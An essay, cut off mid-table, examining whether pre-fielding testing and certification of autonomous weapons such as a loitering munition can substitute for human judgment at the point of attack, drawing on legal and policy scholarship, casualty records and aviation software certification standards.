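# Testing and certifying autonomous weapons as a substitute for human judgment at the point of attack

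## What certification before fielding is asked to replace

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. The best known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended US warships against incoming missiles since 1980 and searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement (Aurel Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets designers build weapons for a wider range of targets in busier surroundings, where mistakes are easier to make and more likely to kill bystanders.

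Some people argue that if a weapon is tested well enough and certified by a responsible authority, commanders can trust it to choose its targets unsupervised, much as airlines trust certified software to help fly an aircraft. The engineer Mary Cummings, for example, has proposed asking for meaningful human certification of such weapons in place of meaningful human control. This approach relies on front-loaded assurance, meaning evidence and decisions, completed before fielding, that are meant to justify trust in later unsupervised attacks. Such assurance would have to replace situational judgment, a person's assessment of whether a particular attack should go ahead, given the facts of the moment. The person makes that assessment at the point of attack, the moment and place at which force is about to strike a particular person or object.

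### Who picks the target

The definition above comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, and depends on who selects the target. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not, because an operator who names a model has only described a type of target and left the weapon to find one.

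Some existing weapons select their own targets, some do not, and some can be used either way. A missile that flies to coordinates does not select a target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, could keep chasing a target after losing their radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but a person had chosen that target first. The crew of an Israeli Harpy sends it to circle over an area where they may not know of any radar. The Harpy compares any radar signal it picks up with a stored library of hostile ones and dives on a match. Sari points out that a homing missile becomes something closer to a Harpy when its users widen the release settings so that it may lock on to any member of a class within a search area.

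Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American definition the "standard view" and criticize it as too broad because it covers old missile interceptors and landmines (which the directive exempts). The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Government experts meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons used much the same definition in September 2026, though only for weapons that can engage a target lethally. Their chair explained, in a United Nations transcript, that a formation counts as a human choice if personnel identified it themselves, but a class of targets does not if the system determines the objects within it. The experts' wording is a working characterization, not treaty law. The convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls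 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### A loitering munition and a hundred square kilometres

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. In the example used here, a commander sets one to find and attack armoured vehicles in an area of 10 km by 10 km for one hour, and may lose contact with it soon after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that militaries are expected to use such weapons where communications are poor or absent, and that US policy does not prohibit them.

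This munition is an autonomous weapon because "armoured vehicles" names a class. Just Security reads the American directive the same way, saying that a description as broad as "any armored vehicle" probably does not count as a group that an operator has selected. Ukrainian intelligence has attributed roughly the example's ability to a real munition, the Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025.

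A munition that targets armoured vehicles has a harder task than the Harpy, which homes in on the signals that radars emit. Armoured vehicles emit no such signal, so the munition has to rely on a target profile, a set of features, such as an outline or a heat pattern, that its software has learned from images to treat as signs of a target. Sari describes such features as proxies for the ones that matter in law. The weapon is only as reliable as these proxies, and an outline may not distinguish an armoured ambulance from an armoured troop carrier, because the two can share a hull.

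### Verification, validation, testing and certification

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. If one requirement is "stop searching 60 minutes after activation", engineers verify it by inspecting the software timer and running the munition at high and low temperatures to see whether it stops.

Validation means checking that a system which meets its requirements also does what its users need in its real setting. Suppose the requirements describe an armoured vehicle as a tracked hull with a turret. A munition that recognises every such vehicle passes verification, but it fails validation if the enemy drives wheeled carriers, or if the software mistakes the tracked excavators at a local quarry for tanks. In both cases the requirement is wrong, and checking the munition against it would not reveal the error.

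Test and evaluation means running the system under chosen conditions and judging the results. In developmental testing, the engineers who build the munition fly it over parked tanks and lorries, vary the height and light, and fix what goes wrong. In operational testing, troops use it in realistic operations. A unit plans a mission and launches the munition during an exercise while an opposing team hides its vehicles under nets and puts out decoys. The Department of Defense requires both kinds of testing and wants confidence that the weapon will work against adversaries who adapt to it.

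Certification is a formal decision by a responsible authority that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. An official might sign a document allowing the munition to attack armoured vehicles in open desert by day. In the United States, such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials. The signature commits the official to the view that the remaining risk is tolerable, but it adds no evidence. The American directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that nobody intended to attack, to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. It lists unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. Whoever certifies a weapon therefore accepts its expected errors in general, before anyone can say where they will occur.

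### Four tasks at the point of attack

A person who decides whether an attack should go ahead has several tasks, and work done beforehand can replace some of them much more fully than others.

**Identifying the object.** Military staffs may spend days or weeks developing a target on paper, but NATO doctrine still requires whoever fires to establish, just before the attack, that the object in front of them is the valid target in the file. Sari explains that the file alone is not enough, because someone can know that mobile rocket launchers as a class are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has just found is a launcher or a lorry. Of the four tasks, this one looks most like ordinary engineering, since testers can show the munition thousands of vehicles and count its mistakes.

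**Resolving doubt about the target's status.** Somebody has to decide whether an identification is certain enough to justify an attack. A person who is unsure can look from another angle, wait, or ask a neighbouring unit. National manuals require different levels of certainty: Norway's requires that the target be more likely than not lawful, while France's requires reasonable certainty. Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a misidentification would bring. Software can easily apply a fixed threshold, but a munition that attacks at 90 per cent confidence will treat a lone vehicle on a hillside and a vehicle outside a clinic alike unless its designers made it distinguish between them. Doubt can also remain after a correct identification, as when the object is certainly a tank but its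 crew may be trying to surrender.

**Weighing expected civilian harm.** An attacker must weigh the harm that an attack may do to civilians against the military advantage it should bring. Nobody can finish this comparison before the weapon has found a possible target, because it depends on which vehicle is the target, where it is and who is near it. Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI systems cannot make such value-laden judgments. Designers can avoid the problem by having the munition break off its attack at any sign of civilians. This is technically easier but makes the munition much less useful. It also works poorly for protecting civilian property, because a munition that broke off near every house or barn could not attack most targets in farmland.

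**Calling the attack off.** The judgment about whether to attack continues until impact. The Harpy already performs a simple version of this task by abandoning its dive if the radar stops transmitting. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the intended time and area. Such rules work when someone has foreseen the condition and a sensor can detect it, but people also stop for reasons nobody wrote down. For example, a bus may pull up beside the tank, or a commander who can no longer contact the munition may hear over the radio that there is a ceasefire.

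### What people can know before launch

The makers, the testers and the commander each know different relevant things about the munition, and their knowledge goes out of date in different ways.

| | Can know before launch | Can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | The target profile, the images behind it, the limits of the sensor, the confidence threshold | The enemy adds armour or camouflage that alters a vehicle's outline; either side puts captured vehicles to use |
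| Testers | How often the munition found or mistook vehicles in the conditions they tried | Smoke, weather, jamming or decoys create conditions they did not try |
| Commander | The latest reports of enemy units, friendly troops, villages and traffic; the orders in force | Vehicles and people come and go; a crew surrenders; friendly troops advance; the orders change |

The commander's knowledge goes out of date fastest. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h crosses the square in 20 minutes, so the traffic inside it could be completely replaced three times within the hour. If the last reconnaissance took place 20 minutes before activation, its information is 80 minutes old by the last moment the munition might strike.

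Just Security describes a related case. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time they arrive the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander selected a group that no longer exists in the form the commander saw. Even when a human chooses the original target, the passage of time can leave the weapon to choose what to attack.

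Front-loaded assurance draws mostly on the first two rows of the table, while the four tasks depend heavily on the third. This is a serious problem, but a defender of certification can reasonably reply that testers have to show that the munition will respond correctly if a bus stops beside the tank, not predict whether one will. Whether they can show this depends on how many such situations they can think of and test, and on whether anyone can specify the correct response in advance.

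### Three versions of the claim

People who trust certification may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the strongest version of the proposal, certification replaces situational judgment everywhere, so forces may use the certified munition wherever they are fighting without anyone assessing its individual attacks. This would require the weapon to perform all four tasks acceptably in any conditions a war might produce. American policy does not assume that a certificate is valid everywhere. The Department of Defense tells commanders to use these weapons consistently with their testing and certification, and it requires new approval when the intended targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved.

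The second version lets certification replace human judgment only within an operating envelope, meaning the places, times, target types and conditions for which people have tested and approved the weapon. For the munition, the envelope might cover tanks in desert, by day, far from any village. Inside the envelope, nobody judges the individual attack. The commander must still judge at launch whether this particular square belongs inside the envelope and will stay there for an hour. Part of the judgment therefore moves from the point of attack to the launch, where the commander assesses an area instead of a vehicle.

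In the third version, certification supports judgment and never replaces it. A commander uses test results to decide how far to trust the munition's sensor, and a person is accountable for the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closest to this position. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people cannot delegate to a machine the decision that an attack is lawful. It asks the user to assess, at activation, every strike the weapon might make throughout its area and period of operation, but it does not insist that a person approve each one. Sari objects that the attacker's duty to verify targets concerns particular vehicles, and at activation there is no particular vehicle to assess.

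Read literally, the third version forbids the munition's unsupervised hour, because a person would have to look at each vehicle before the strike. The ICRC's reading permits the hour only if the square is so empty and the time so short that the commander can vouch in advance for whatever the munition may hit. The munition would then behave much as it does under the second version, but the person answering for the attack would be a commander looking at that day's reports instead of an official who signed a certificate months earlier without knowing where the munition would fly.

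## The argument for certifying the weapon instead of judging each attack

The case for certifying an autonomous weapon instead of judging each attack begins with how armies treat soldiers. Armies send soldiers into battle once training has given good grounds for confidence in them, without expecting them to be infallible. Designers and testers have to supply those grounds for an autonomous weapon, as instructors do for a recruit. People who choose targets in the middle of a fight often choose wrongly, and they tend to choose better when they have time to think. If tests show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than people would in its place, a state that still insists on a human decision for each attack is accepting deaths it could have avoided.

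### The soldier as an autonomous system

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn (2016) observes that every army already uses autonomous weapon systems, namely soldiers. A soldier reasons independently, and no commander can be certain that he or she will obey the law. States may still lawfully send soldiers to fight because training and command make lawful conduct likely. Corn thinks a machine should be judged the same way, by how confident its users can be that it will comply with the law.

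A legal review of a new rifle settles little about whether it will be used lawfully, because that depends far more on the person who aims it. Corn argues that an autonomous weapon's compliance with the law, by contrast, depends "almost exclusively" on its development, because the commander releases it under criteria that others wrote earlier and then has very little influence on what it does. Corn compares this to sending a recruit into combat straight from basic training, except that even the recruit would pick up something of the unit's habits and the commander's attitude.

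Corn concludes from this that the force that wants the weapon must state precisely what task it is for and what limits apply. National authorities must set standards and refuse to field anything that fails them, and the lawyers who review the weapon must understand its software. Corn would require more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier, partly because nobody can retrain the weapon in the unit and partly because experts can inspect software more thoroughly than a mind. If the weapon causes a foreseeable violation and the procurement process was inadequate, Corn wants the official who approved it to be criminally responsible. Existing doctrine does not easily cover such officials, because it applies to people who command others.

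Certifying the weapon in advance moves much of the legal work from the battlefield to the laboratory, but each situation must still be judged. A trained soldier still looks at a target before firing, and so does the machine in Corn's chapter, which is about weapons that reason about as well as a person. In 2016 Corn did not expect armed forces to be able to buy such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and said that developing the necessary judgment might prove impossible. Corn would forbid the weapon's use if nobody could develop that judgment or validate the weapon.

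For less capable weapons, Corn relies on the setting. The Phalanx gun is no better than a landmine at telling a civilian from a combatant. Many states ban anti-personnel mines but hardly any object to the Phalanx, because a fast, low object heading for a warship at sea is almost certainly a missile, whereas anyone may step on a mine. The loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles in a 10 km square falls between these two. It reasons far less well than Corn's imagined machine, so his argument supports using it only where the setting makes it unlikely to hit civilians. Somebody still has to decide whether a given square meets that condition.

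### Two layers of target identification

Cummings, who flew fighters for the US Navy before becoming a professor of robotics, makes the case for certification in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). Campaigners for a ban prefer meaningful human control as the standard, but Cummings objects that nobody agrees what it means. It might mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches until impact and can abort. The second option gives a hurried and overloaded operator a task that people do badly. The complaint about vagueness persists, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames the principle for much of the stalemate in treaty talks. DiNapoli still defends the principle in *The End of the Loop* (2026), arguing for it as the standard for the US Department of Defense.

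Cummings divides the identification of a target into two layers and wants people to certify both. In the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker determines that the target is legitimate and that attacking it would be lawful, and sets the conditions under which the attack may proceed. In the design layer, people certify that the weapon can find and engage that target with better odds than a human would have. For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings asks for proof that the weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances at recognising the target, responding to events and following the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire.

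Two incidents illustrate why Cummings distrusts human control. In the first, on 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. All 26 people aboard died, including allied officers and Kurdish personnel. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the shootdown.

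In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the mistake.

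Cummings treats the incidents as examples of two kinds of mission. The warehouse was a static target that planners could study for days, so attacking it should have involved little uncertainty. The helicopters were moving, unknown targets that people had to identify quickly. In 2019 Cummings considered machines ready for the first kind of mission but not at all ready for the second, because computer vision was too easily fooled. An algorithm that recognised an upright school bus could fail when the bus lay on its side, as vehicles on battlefields often do. Cummings concluded that, for the time being, people had to keep identifying moving targets even though they do it poorly.

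Because armoured vehicles move, the loitering munition did not qualify for certification in 2019 under Cummings's own criteria, and it would need new evidence to qualify.

The US government indemnifies weapon manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield. Cummings would end that protection, especially for autonomous weapons, and would require both manufacturers and the forces that buy from them to certify the weapons to international standards, which do not yet exist. Cummings and Corn agree that responsibility should rest with the people who made the decision. Without some such change, certification would relieve the commander of blame for a bad attack without making anyone else responsible.

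### The record of human error

Larry Lewis, an analyst of military operations, reviewed the evidence on human mistakes for the research centre CNA (2018). He found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. It was as common a cause as collateral damage, the cause people usually picture, where a weapon hits a valid target and also kills someone nearby.

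In one case, in Kunar province on 15 May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain observation post saw four people apparently digging on the next ridge, near a position from which attackers had fired on the post before. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack. It killed one girl and wounded four, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass.

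Lewis also counted attacks on friendly forces, which caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in the high-intensity phase of the 2003 Iraq war. In one such attack, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw something orange on a column of vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking the vehicles as friendly. They asked their controller, who told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots then mistook the panels for rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier and wounding four.

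These figures show that human error is a common cause of wrongful deaths, but they do not give an error rate. Misidentification caused half of the casualties, but the figures omit the total number of decisions soldiers made, so they cannot show how many of those decisions were wrong. Shares of friendly fire are even harder to interpret. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, reports that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. That share, 77 per cent, is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight. The paper also cites Lewis's figure as if it covered all civilian casualties in Afghanistan, when it covers only those that US forces caused. A fair comparison between people and machines would require data on how often each makes mistakes when facing the same scenes.

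Psychology helps explain the errors. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. In one experiment he describes, military cadets had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or an ordinary object. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. In another, naval air-defence officers gave most weight to evidence that supported the conclusion they had already reached, and experienced officers did this as much as trainees.

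Heller argues that putting a supervisor over the machine does not remove the problem and adds new ones. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, and neither expertise nor warnings reliably prevent this. Warnings can also make people distrust the computer too much. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from the ship's own combat system, which showed the aircraft climbing, not descending towards them. A supervisor who has watched an uneventful screen for an hour is also likely to make mistakes when suddenly faced with a decision.

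Trabucco and Heller use the grass-cutting girls to show how a proper comparison might begin. To hold fire, a soldier or a machine must recognise the clothing as civilian, see no insignia, recognise the activity as cutting grass and recognise the object as a sickle. Researchers would measure how well machines and soldiers do each of these things now, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which each does better. A machine would have had some clear advantages in Kunar. It would not have been frightened by a week of attacks, and it would not have been holding a rifle, which experiments suggest makes people more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

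The two authors admit that they have only an impression of the answer, because nobody has done the research, and that machine judgment lagged behind human judgment when they wrote. Their example of progress is a security scanner that identifies, with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway or turnstile. Identifying a sickle on a ridge across a valley is much harder, and the machine would still have to interpret the sight of four people digging.

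### Attacks that people stopped

Casualty records can capture every mistaken attack, but they are a poor guide to what human judgment achieves because an attack called off in time leaves no casualties. A pilot who looks again and flies home usually doesn't enter the statistics, so most known cases of restraint are ones in which it came late.

One of them occurred in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. A drone crew had followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours, believing they carried fighters. Analysts watching the same video reported children, but the crew did not tell the troops who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters struck the vehicles. Their pilots then saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear, so they stopped firing and radioed that they might have hit civilians. Lewis puts the civilian casualties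 at 23. Human judgment failed when the attack was launched, but the pilots' judgment stopped it before the helicopters killed or wounded more people.

Something similar happened at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in March 2003. An A-10 pilot mistook a company of US Marines for enemy trucks and attacked it at least eight times. The attacks stopped after about 20 minutes, when someone realized they might be friendly fire. By then, American fire had killed at least ten Marines.

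Soldiers also sometimes hold back when the law would let them fire. Heller retells a story from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's comrades would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant and notes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers shoot when they may, so this kind of mercy cannot matter much to the argument. That seems right for lawful targets, but the pilots over Uruzgan noticed that their target was not lawful.

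Cummings expects machines to become better than people at calling off attacks too. In the last seconds of its flight, a future weapon might detect a child and steer itself to a less harmful point, which no person can do with today's missiles. If engineers can build such a weapon, it would take over part of the task. But the pilots in Uruzgan recognised women by the colours of their clothes, and it is not obvious that anyone would have written that cue into a requirement beforehand.

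### Deciding earlier

Heller prefers certification mainly because it places the decision at a calmer time, with the people best able to make it. Soldiers and supervisors decide during battle and have to rely on quick intuition, whereas the people who program and activate a weapon have time to deliberate, consult others and consider alternatives, and suffer less from fatigue, noise and anger.

Lewis offers some support for this argument from the war in Afghanistan. In May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, and the new commander of the international force, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how it planned operations. Staffs looked for risks to civilians in advance and placed snipers so that troops would need artillery and bombs less. They also studied normal life in each area so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for hostile activity.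 Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own safety. Lewis credits much of this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure.

However, the Afghan experience supports early work in which planners studied a specific area shortly before a specific operation and a person still decided whether to fire. Certification comes much earlier, before anyone knows the area or the operation. General rules issued at a distance worked less well in Afghanistan. Lewis notes that a list of conditions for approving operations in 2005 and command directives in 2007 and 2008 all failed to solve the problem. Several things changed together after 2009, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

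Calm deliberation does not guarantee a correct decision either. The analysts and officials who chose the Belgrade target worked well away from the fighting, under the conditions Heller recommends, but the building they chose was an embassy. The bomb worked properly, so stricter certification would not have prevented the mistake. The error lay in the strategic layer, where Cummings places the most meaningful form of human control. Haste does not fully explain the Uruzgan strike, because the crew had watched the vehicles for hours.

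Using a loitering munition may not move the decision to attack to a calmer moment. A programmer works in an office, but a commander may launch the munition in the middle of a battle, short of sleep and with troops under fire. That commander is in much the same condition as the soldiers whose judgment Heller distrusts. The programmer will reason better, as Heller expects, but cannot know what will be in the target area on the day of the attack.

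### What the Tomahawk can and cannot do

Cummings's best example of a weapon that outperforms people is the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can fly over 1,000 miles and strike within metres of its aim point. It navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored digital map, without machine learning. A pilot bombing the same target would be less accurate, might be tired and could be shot down. Cummings argues that commanders should prefer the missile for legitimate static targets, and this is hard to dispute.

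The Tomahawk, though, attacks a place that people have already selected. Cummings calls it a hybrid of automated and autonomous technology, but under the American directive it is not an autonomous weapon. Before launch, planning staffs have identified the building, resolved doubts about its use and weighed the likely harm to civilians, work that Cummings describes as long and laborious. The missile's accuracy is evidence that machines can deliver explosives better than pilots, but not that they can do the staffs' work. A munition searching for armoured vehicles has to do some of that work itself, on objects that no staff has examined, so its supporters cannot rely on the Tomahawk's record.

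### Averages and copied errors

If a weapon passes Cummings's test and makes fewer mistakes than people do, whether that is enough depends on which mistakes remain. Suppose that crews reviewing 1,000 vehicles they should leave alone would wrongly attack 30, nearly all of them unmarked lorries driving among enemy units. The weapon would wrongly attack only ten, but four of these would be ambulances with large red crosses on their roofs, an error that almost no crew would make. Cummings's example of an overturned school bus suggests that this worry is realistic, since algorithms can fail to recognise objects that any person would.

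A defender of certification can answer that testers should count each kind of error separately and set a stricter limit for mistaken attacks on ambulances than on lorries. Any serious scheme would have to do this. But officials would need to list the kinds of error in advance and decide how much worse one is than another, and they may fail to list the worst ones.

A further difficulty is that munitions from one production line run the same software, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them, whereas soldiers usually make different mistakes at different times. Suppose that a force launches 100 munitions a day for 50 days, and each comes across one vehicle it should spare. Human crews would get 5 per cent of these decisions wrong, independently of one another, or about five a day. The munitions would get 2 per cent wrong, but all 100 errors would fall on the one day when a kind of dust haze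 exposes a flaw they share.

| | Crews | Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate over the 50 days | 5 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Wrongful attacks in total | 250 | 100 |
| Wrongful attacks on an ordinary day | About 5 | 0 |
| Wrongful attacks on the day of the haze | About 5 | 100 |

The munitions save 150 vehicles over the whole period, but they also destroy 100 in a single day, which might mean an entire column of refugees or an allied battalion. A commander who hears of five bad attacks by crews can order the other crews to stop and look again, but munitions that have already left radio range will carry on attacking. The article *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* quotes a related warning that the small missteps of ordinary combat could grow into catastrophes before anyone can intervene. Testers may also miss such a flaw if none of their trials takes place in the haze.

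People's errors are not fully independent either. The biases that Heller describes push many soldiers toward the same errors, and one wrong intelligence report can mislead a whole brigade. Engineers who find a flaw in shared software can also correct it in every weapon at once, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. Still, people who look at the same scene often see different things, and their disagreement is a warning that something may be wrong. In Uruzgan the analysts saw children where the drone crew saw fighters, and the attack might not have happened if the troops on the ground had known about the disagreement. A hundred copies of one program give the same answer to the same image, so none can check the others.

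The number of attacks matters as well as the rate of error. If the force in the example had enough crews for only 1,000 of the 5,000 encounters, the crews would have made 50 wrongful attacks, while the more accurate munitions, covering all 5,000, would have made 100. The claim that certified weapons save lives assumes that they replace attacks people would have carried out anyway. Governments may also go to war more readily if autonomous weapons reduce the number of people killed and injured in fighting. Heller regards this larger version of the problem as the most persuasive objection to such weapons.

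### Whether anyone can run the test

This argument depends on someone being able to measure how a weapon will perform. Corn assumes this is possible and expects information-technology experts to find faults in a machine's reasoning with far more certainty than anyone can find them in a person's, but his chapter does not address how they would do it. Cummings, an engineer writing three years later, said that engineers did not know how to test learning systems for such errors and could not predict when a vision algorithm would misidentify an object. The same difficulty affected driverless cars and surgical robots. Lewis likewise expected traditional testing methods to be unsuited to systems that adapt over time. Testers would also need to determine statistically how many trials it takes to support a claim that a weapon outperforms people.

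Corn and Cummings disagree about the state of testing, and the argument depends on which of them is right. Corn's rule is that no one may field a weapon unless someone can validate its compliance. If Cummings was right, that rule forbade the weapons whose use Corn was defending in principle.

Cummings has since become more cautious about at least one kind of AI. Cummings's 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban on using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control or guide any weapon. The ban would last until engineers can predict when such systems will make things up and developers have access to realistic test facilities. The paper relies heavily on error rates for GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so its figures are weak evidence about current systems. Its central demand does not depend on those figures,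 because a system that fails rarely but unpredictably is still hard to certify when nobody can say which attacks to keep it away from. The paper also describes a drone's vision system labelling a truck as a tank, with enough confidence that a munition with a 90 per cent confidence threshold would attack it. The paper calls this a very common problem.

### Testing as a precondition

Even if people judge badly in combat, certification is not necessarily an acceptable substitute for their judgment. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* treats rigorous testing before deployment as a state's moral duty, separate from its duty to consider carefully which tasks to give to machines and which to people. Testing informs that choice. Evaluators should compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job, and may find that a person should keep part of the job. They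 should continue testing after the weapon enters service and repeat some tests when it moves to a new environment.

The article also distinguishes trusting something because it behaves predictably from trusting it because it acts on the right values. The second kind of trust is why people rely on a good colleague to cope with a situation that neither of them foresaw. Test results mainly provide the first kind, and the second is much harder to establish for a machine. The article argues that testers should work towards both, and it favours giving a weapon more independence gradually, the way hospitals supervise junior doctors less as they gain experience.

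Lewis reaches a similar position from operational evidence. He thinks people put too much faith in having a human pull the trigger, but concludes that human judgment remains essential. He would spread it across planning, policy, testing and targeting, and would start with settings such as undersea warfare, where civilians are rare. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly treats human involvement as a matter of when, where and how commanders use these weapons.

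*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes combining certification with a required human role. It asks Congress to require evidence that AI systems are robust and open to oversight before the military awards a contract. The group's reasoning resembles Corn's, since it argues that design choices largely determine how well anyone can supervise a system later. But it concludes that Congress should also set a minimum level of human involvement in law. Semi-autonomous operation would be the default, and fully autonomous attack would be an exception tailored to a particular mission. Even if the loitering munition passed every test, its commander would still need a reason specific to the mission to let it attack autonomously.

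## How flight-control software earns trust without supervision

People who want to certify autonomous weapons often have airliners in mind. On a modern airliner, computers move the elevators, ailerons and rudder many times a second, and nobody approves the individual movements. Manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator before the aircraft carries passengers, so much of the evidence for trusting the software is gathered before then. But pilots still supervise the aircraft as a whole. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft or engines, not software separately, because many dangerous situations arise when supposedly separate systems interact unexpectedly.

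### From hazards to one in a billion

Certification begins with a hazard assessment. The manufacturer's engineers list each system's functions, work out what would happen if a function stopped or operated when it should not, and rate how severe the result would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to this process for large aeroplanes, gives a maximum probability for each class of severity. The last column of the table shows the level of rigour the software standard requires for software whose failure could have an effect of that severity.

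| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
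| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Engineers usually meet the strictest targets by adding backups. If each of two independent pumps fails about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. That figure is wrong if one cause, such as contaminated fluid, can stop both pumps. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and manufacturers generally cannot get an exception by arguing that a part is extremely reliable.

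The figure of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that about a tenth of these resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the risk. The target therefore applies to each such failure separately. The FAA adds that meeting the target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

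The method has limits that matter for weapons. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting, because emergencies vary too much for it to define scenarios for calculating a probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Battles vary at least as much. The FAA's list of external events that engineers must consider includes gusts, ice and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. That exclusion matters because an enemy will study a weapon to find its weaknesses.

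### What DO-178C requires of software

Pumps wear out, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it receives inputs for which someone wrote the wrong instructions, and complex software can receive too many combinations of inputs for anyone to test them all. The FAA accepts development assurance for such software. This is a planned effort to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

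RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the main standard for this work, DO-178C, in December 2011. It sets objectives for planning, requirements, reviews, tests and records, but does not prescribe a way of programming. The number of objectives rises with the software level. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 71 at Level A, 69 at Level B and none at Level E. At the higher levels, people who did not write the software must do more of the checking.

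Developers keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests, and link the code back to the requirement. This is called traceability. For example, ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift after landing, and they must not open fully in flight. Engineers might therefore require the software to open the spoilers only if the pilots have armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. A programmer writes code to meet this requirement, and a tester derives tests from the requirement instead of from the code. Developers must explain or remove any code that has no requirement behind it, because it might do something nobody wanted.

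Testers also need a rule for deciding when they have tested the code thoroughly enough. At Level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false input, such as whether the wheels are spinning, and a decision is the expression that combines the conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The spoiler decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

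| Test | Armed | Weight on landing gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
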